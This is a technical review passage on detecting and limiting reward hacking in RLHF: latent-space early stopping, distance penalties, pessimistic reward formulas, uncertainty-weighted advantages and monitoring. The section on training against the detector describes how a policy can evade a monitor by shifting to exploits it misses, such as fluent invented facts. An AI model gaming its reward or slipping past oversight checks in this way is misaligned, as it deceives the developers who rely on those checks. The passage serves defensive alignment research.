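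## Acting on a warning during training

A developer can use a latent measure to stop training, to subtract a penalty from the reward, to give uncertain rewards less weight, or to decide which responses people should label. Each use needs something different from the measure:

| Action | What the measure has to do |
|---|---|
| Stop training | Change, on average over many responses, soon after the policy starts to exploit the reward |
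| Subtract a penalty | Rise with the likely error in a single response's reward, even while the policy trains to lower the measure |
| Give a reward less weight | Estimate the size of the error in the reward's own units |
| Ask for labels | Be high where new labels would change the reward model, and low where people simply disagree |

Stopping asks the least, because an average is enough and the policy gains nothing by lowering the measure.

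### Stopping when responses form a distant cluster

*InfoRM* monitors the policy with the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). At each evaluation, the policy answers a set of test prompts and an algorithm clusters the answers by their latents. The CSI is the sum, over all clusters, of the number of answers in the cluster times the distance from its centre to the nearest SFT response. If 1,000 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the CSI is 200. If 100 of the answers at a later evaluation are repetitive text and form their own cluster at a distance of 8, the CSI rises to 980.

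The stopping rule compares the size of the latest change in the CSI with the average size of all earlier changes, and stops training if the ratio exceeds ten. An invented run shows how it works:

| Evaluation | CSI | Size of change | Average of earlier changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 220 | 20 | – | – |
| 3 | 210 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 235 | 25 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 225 | 10 | 18.3 | 0.5 |
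| 6 | 980 | 755 | 16.3 | 46 |

Training stops at the sixth evaluation. The rule suits abrupt failures like the one in *InfoRM*, where the CSI of a policy trained against a standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It reacts much more slowly to gradual failures. If the change doubled at every evaluation, the ratio would first exceed ten at the eleventh change, which would be 1,024 times as large as the first. The rule can also stop a healthy run if the first change is tiny. A developer can reduce both problems by ignoring the first few evaluations and adding a fixed upper limit on the CSI.

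*InfoRM* acknowledges that its monitoring has some delay and requires running the models on test data. The rule can't trigger until the distant cluster has formed and the next evaluation has run. A developer should therefore save the policy at every evaluation and return to the version saved before the jump. That version may already be worse than an earlier one if quality started to fall before the cluster formed.

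Miao and colleagues replaced the CSI with MOP, the outlier share, and used it to decide when to stop training a Llama2-7B policy against a standard reward model. GPT-4 rated the stopped policy well above the one that trained to the end, and also above one trained with a policy KL penalty. The full run is easy to beat because its quality had already collapsed. A harder comparison would be stopping at a fixed step chosen on a small validation set, which needs no latent.

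### Subtracting latent distance from the reward

Instead of stopping, a developer can discourage outliers throughout training. Miao and colleagues train the policy to maximise

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\, d(x,y),$$

where $d$ is the response's Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They recommend a $\gamma$ of 0.1. In a 128-dimensional latent, an ordinary SFT response has a distance of about 11 and loses 1.1 points of reward. A response at a distance of 40 loses 4, so its reward has to be 2.9 points higher to be equally attractive.

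The penalty grows in proportion to the distance, which limits what it can prevent. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. With a linear decoder, moving one unit away from the centre can raise the reward by at most $s$, the standard deviation of the reward across SFT responses. If $s$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the policy still gains 0.9 for every unit it moves in the most rewarding direction, however far it has already gone. The penalty only removes the incentive for long moves that bring little reward. If $\gamma$ is larger than $s$, every move away from the centre adds more penalty than reward. With a penalty of $c\,d^2$, the policy would do best at a finite distance of $s/(2c)$. InfoRM's real decoder is nonlinear and the policy can't reach every latent, so actual training is less clear-cut. Still, the right $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the reward, which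 a developer should check before using 0.1.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy with the latent penalty, and how often it preferred the opponent. The rest are ties.

| Language model | Prompts | Against InfoRM alone | Against InfoRM with policy KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Helpful | 28.2 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 13.0 |
| | Harmless | 39.2 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful | 31.5 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 15.9 |
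| | Harmless | 42.0 / 20.3 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 31.5 / 28.1 | 51.2 / 17.0 |
| | Harmless | 34.8 / 19.6 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Helpful | 25.8 / 20.8 | 62.4 / 16.8 |
| | Harmless | 43.6 / 17.9 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM's policy got worse late in training, the latent penalty helped a lot, but it was only 4 to 6 points ahead of the policy KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, it was ahead by 34 to 46 points. Most of that lead seems to come from harm done by the policy KL penalty, because InfoRM with no penalty trailed the latent penalty by only 3 to 12 points on the same prompts. Miao and colleagues explain that the policy KL penalty restricts the probability of every token, while the latent penalty leaves the wording free as long as the latent stays close to those of the SFT responses. That fits the results, but the results would also fit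 if the policy KL penalty was too strong for helpfulness prompts. Miao and colleagues tuned its weight by hand over eight values from 0.0001 to 1. Win rates at each value, separated by type of prompt, would show how much of the lead depends on tuning.

On Llama2-7B, the latent penalty's lead over InfoRM alone shrank to 2.3 points on helpfulness and 8.7 on harmlessness when there were two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. The penalty is therefore most useful when the policy would otherwise exploit the reward heavily.

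### The argument from pessimism

Pessimistic reinforcement learning trains a policy on the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is theoretically equivalent to this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top h$ of the entries of a fixed latent $h$. The comparisons pin down the weights well in directions in which the compared responses often differ, and poorly in the others. The plausible weights then form an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\theta$, and the lowest plausible reward is

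$$\hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}.$$

Here $B$ sets the size of the ellipsoid, and $\Sigma$ sums the squares and products of the latent differences over all comparisons. Suppose $B$ is 4 and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with an entry of 1,000 for a common feature and 10 for a rare one. The penalty is then 0.06 for one unit of the common feature and 0.63 for one unit of the rare one.

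To turn this into the latent penalty, the derivation replaces $\Sigma$ with a matrix computed from SFT responses. The replacement is valid if the compared responses are independent draws from the SFT model and the latents have mean zero. The experiments don't meet the first condition, because the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT conversations while the comparisons came from Anthropic's existing dataset. Two responses to the same prompt also share a topic. A latent direction that encodes the topic can vary widely across SFT responses but hardly at all within a comparison. The distance then implies that the weight in that direction is well known, even though the comparisons provide almost no information about it.

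Pessimism was first stated using one worst-case set of weights for the whole policy. The derivation also replaces this with a separate worst-case set for each response and treats the two versions as equal. Suppose half of the responses have a feature value of 1, the other half have −1, and the weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Any single weight gives an average reward of 0, but using the worst weight for each response gives −1. In general, the per-response version is only a lower bound on the original, so it can be far more cautious.

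The derivation also gives a distance from the origin and only then moves the centre to the SFT average. Moving the centre is easier to defend, because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. It therefore makes sense to calculate the lowest plausible value for a response's reward advantage over an average SFT response, which gives a distance from the SFT average.

Finally, $\Sigma$ is a sum over comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve the pessimistic penalty. The Mahalanobis distance uses an average covariance, so it doesn't shrink as data accumulates unless the developer lowers $\gamma$. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* keeps the sum, which makes it a more direct starting point for a developer who wants a pessimistic penalty. Neither the sum nor the average corrects a preference for padding that the annotators share.

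### The same uncertainty can raise or lower a reward

Pessimism is a choice of objective, and uncertainty alone doesn't imply it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards and ask what number the policy should train on. They derive two answers for training with a policy KL penalty of weight $\tau$:

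$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \tau \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big], \qquad \tilde r_{\text{pess}} = -\tau \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

The optimistic formula comes from treating the policy as a Bayesian inference. With a known reward, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of a response by $e^{r/\tau}$. If the reward is uncertain, the policy uses the average of that factor, which high possible rewards dominate. The pessimistic formula comes from imagining an adversary who picks the reward distribution but is penalized, with a weight also set by $\tau$, for departing from the one the developer believes.

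If the distribution is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the optimistic formula becomes $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\tau)$ and the pessimistic one becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.5$, a response with a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has an effective reward of 3 under the optimistic formula and 1 under the pessimistic one. The optimistic formula would therefore rank it above a response whose reward is known to be exactly 1.8, while the pessimistic formula would rank it below.

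Several ways of combining an ensemble turn out to be special cases of the pessimistic formula. It approaches the mean of the members when $\tau$ is very large and the lowest member when $\tau$ is very small. The common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance matches the Gaussian case. For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 3 and the other two give it −1, so that the mean is 2.2:

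| $\tau$ | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Gaussian approximation to the pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.78 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 2.94 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

The last value is lower than any member's score, so no distribution over those scores could produce it. Hahami and colleagues note this failure but still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, where the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. Even the variance is hard to estimate from few models, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five.

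This account is also relevant to the latent penalty, because the variance of a response's reward is proportional to the squared distance if the reward is linear and the uncertainty about its weights is Gaussian. The pessimistic formula would then subtract the squared distance, which limits how far the policy moves along the rewarding direction.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. For simplicity, it gives the policy KL penalty and the penalty on the adversary's departure the same weight, although the two can differ. Most importantly, the variance has to measure real uncertainty about the reward. The spread that InfoRM's encoder produces would be a bad substitute, because with the variances from the earlier toy calculation and a $\tau$ of 0.5, the pessimistic formula would subtract 0.29 points from responses in an even pair and 0.85 from responses in a clear pair.

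### Giving unreliable rewards less weight

A developer can also keep the reward unchanged but reduce its influence on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and rescales their rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rescaled reward, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. In the paper's example of four responses, a wordy answer gets a false reward of 20 and a good one gets 8. The mean is 9, so after rescaling, the wordy answer has an advantage of 1.66 and the good one has −0.15.

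Their reward model outputs a series of quantiles for each response, for example a value that the true rating should fall below 10% of the time. It has no Gaussian latent, and it trains on numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Conformal prediction then uses held-out ratings to decide how many neighbouring quantile intervals to join, so that the combined interval covers the true rating with, say, 90% probability. With 999 held-out ratings, the program finds how many intervals it takes to cover each one, sorts these counts and takes the 900th smallest.

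The width of the joined interval gives a noise variance $n_i$ for each response. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards leaves an estimate $S$ of the real variation in quality. The method then multiplies the distance from the group mean $\mu$ by a reliability weight:

$$A_i = \frac{S}{S+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt{S}}.$$

In the example, the group variance is about 44. Suppose the wordy answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The average noise variance is 25.75, so $S$ is about 18, and the wordy answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer's advantage stays negative, going from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula still uses the ordinary group mean, which the false reward of 20 has pulled up. A mean weighted by reliability would be about 6.1, and the good answer would rightly be above it.

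The printed formula also seems to overestimate the noise. For 90% coverage, it divides the full width of the interval by 1.645, but a Gaussian's 90% interval is twice 1.645 standard deviations wide. The resulting variance is four times too large, so the method reduces the weight of uncertain responses more than its own noise model implies.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time if the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and holds for finite datasets. Reinforcement learning breaks it because the new responses come from a policy that has moved away from the data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may affect reliability.

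Even without a shift, the 90% coverage is an average over all cases. Intervals that always cover the ratings of ordinary prose and never those of legal contracts meet the target if contracts make up 10% of the cases. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which coverage approaches 90% for almost every kind of response as the data grows. This requires independent samples, learned quantiles that converge to the true ones, and ratings with a single peak, which fails when a question splits annotators into two camps. Training also weakens the average guarantee because it favours responses with high scores, and ratings may fall outside their intervals more often for those responses. The interval is for the rating that annotators would give, so it includes any bias they have towards padding.

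According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments only test how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. On UltraFeedback the figures were 79.4% and 77.0%, and on PKU-SafeRLHF they were 98.5% and 95.5%. Choosing the more predictable half of a fixed test set is useful, but the study didn't train a policy, so it can't show whether the weights stay reliable during optimisation.

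A developer could put a latent distance into the same formula, but the distance isn't in units of reward, so they would first need labelled cases to estimate how large the reward error usually is at each distance.

### When the policy trains against the detector

A warning can become unreliable once the policy is rewarded for avoiding it. Suppose the detector recognises 40 of 50 ways to exploit a reward model. A penalty on the detector's output makes those 40 less rewarding, but the policy can switch to the other 10. For example, a fluent answer with an invented fact may have much the same latent as a correct one, so a distance penalty wouldn't discourage it. The penalty therefore lowers the outlier share whether or not the policy exploits the reward model less often.

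The experiments by Miao and colleagues put the detector under different amounts of pressure:

| Policy trained against | Role of InfoRM's latent | Pressure on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, ensemble or weight-averaged reward model | Monitoring only | None |
| InfoRM | Produces the reward | Indirect |
| InfoRM with the latent penalty | Produces the reward and the penalty | Direct |

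The CSI jump in *InfoRM* and the early-stopping results belong to the first row. In both cases, training did not reward the policy for avoiding the detector, so these are the fairest tests of whether outliers accompany reward hacking. They don't show that the detector would still work if it were part of the objective.

MOP stayed lowest for InfoRM with and without the penalty, and Miao and colleagues take this as confirmation that both reduce reward hacking. For the penalised policy, a low MOP shows little more than that training met its objective, because the penalty lowers the same distance that MOP is based on.

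Choosing settings by MOP has a milder form of the same problem. Miao and colleagues report that MOP rose late in training when $\gamma$ was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 or above. A strong enough penalty would keep MOP low even if the answers became useless, so MOP can rule out penalties that are too weak but not ones that are too strong. To identify penalties that are too strong, they rely on win rates judged by GPT-4, which were highest at 0.1.

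Those win rates are also the best evidence that the penalty works, because GPT-4's judgement is not part of the objective. With the penalty, the win rate on harmlessness prompts no longer fell late in training. But GPT-4 also misses some problems, and these experiments had no gold reward. Adding the latent penalty to the gold-reward simulation in *InfoRM* would be a stricter test. If the gold score kept falling while MOP stayed low, the policy would be exploiting errors that the detector misses.

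A developer can keep a second detector out of training and use it only for monitoring. It should differ from the first in its training data as well as its random seed, since two encoders trained on the same comparisons may discard the same features. If the developer repeatedly uses the second detector's output to choose between policies, this will also tend to select policies that exploit its errors.

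### Asking people for labels

Having people judge the policy's current responses provides an independent check and new training data. Here high uncertainty is a reason to select a response, as in the optimistic formula, because a label on an unfamiliar response can improve the reward model the most. This works only if the measure indicates model uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. Hahami and colleagues mention a cheaper option from earlier work, which is to send uncertain cases to a stronger language model, but the result then depends on that model's errors.

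The developer should also label a random sample of unflagged responses. In the earlier example, the detector missed 20 of the 100 errors, and those 20 were among 830 unflagged responses. A random sample of 200 unflagged responses would contain about five of the missed errors. If later samples contain more errors while the number of flags stays the same, the policy is probably exploiting errors that the detector misses.

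Labeling a hundred near-copies of one outlier adds little, so the selected responses should also differ from each other. Retraining on the new labels changes the latent space, so the developer has to encode the SFT responses again and recompute their mean and covariance before measuring more distances.
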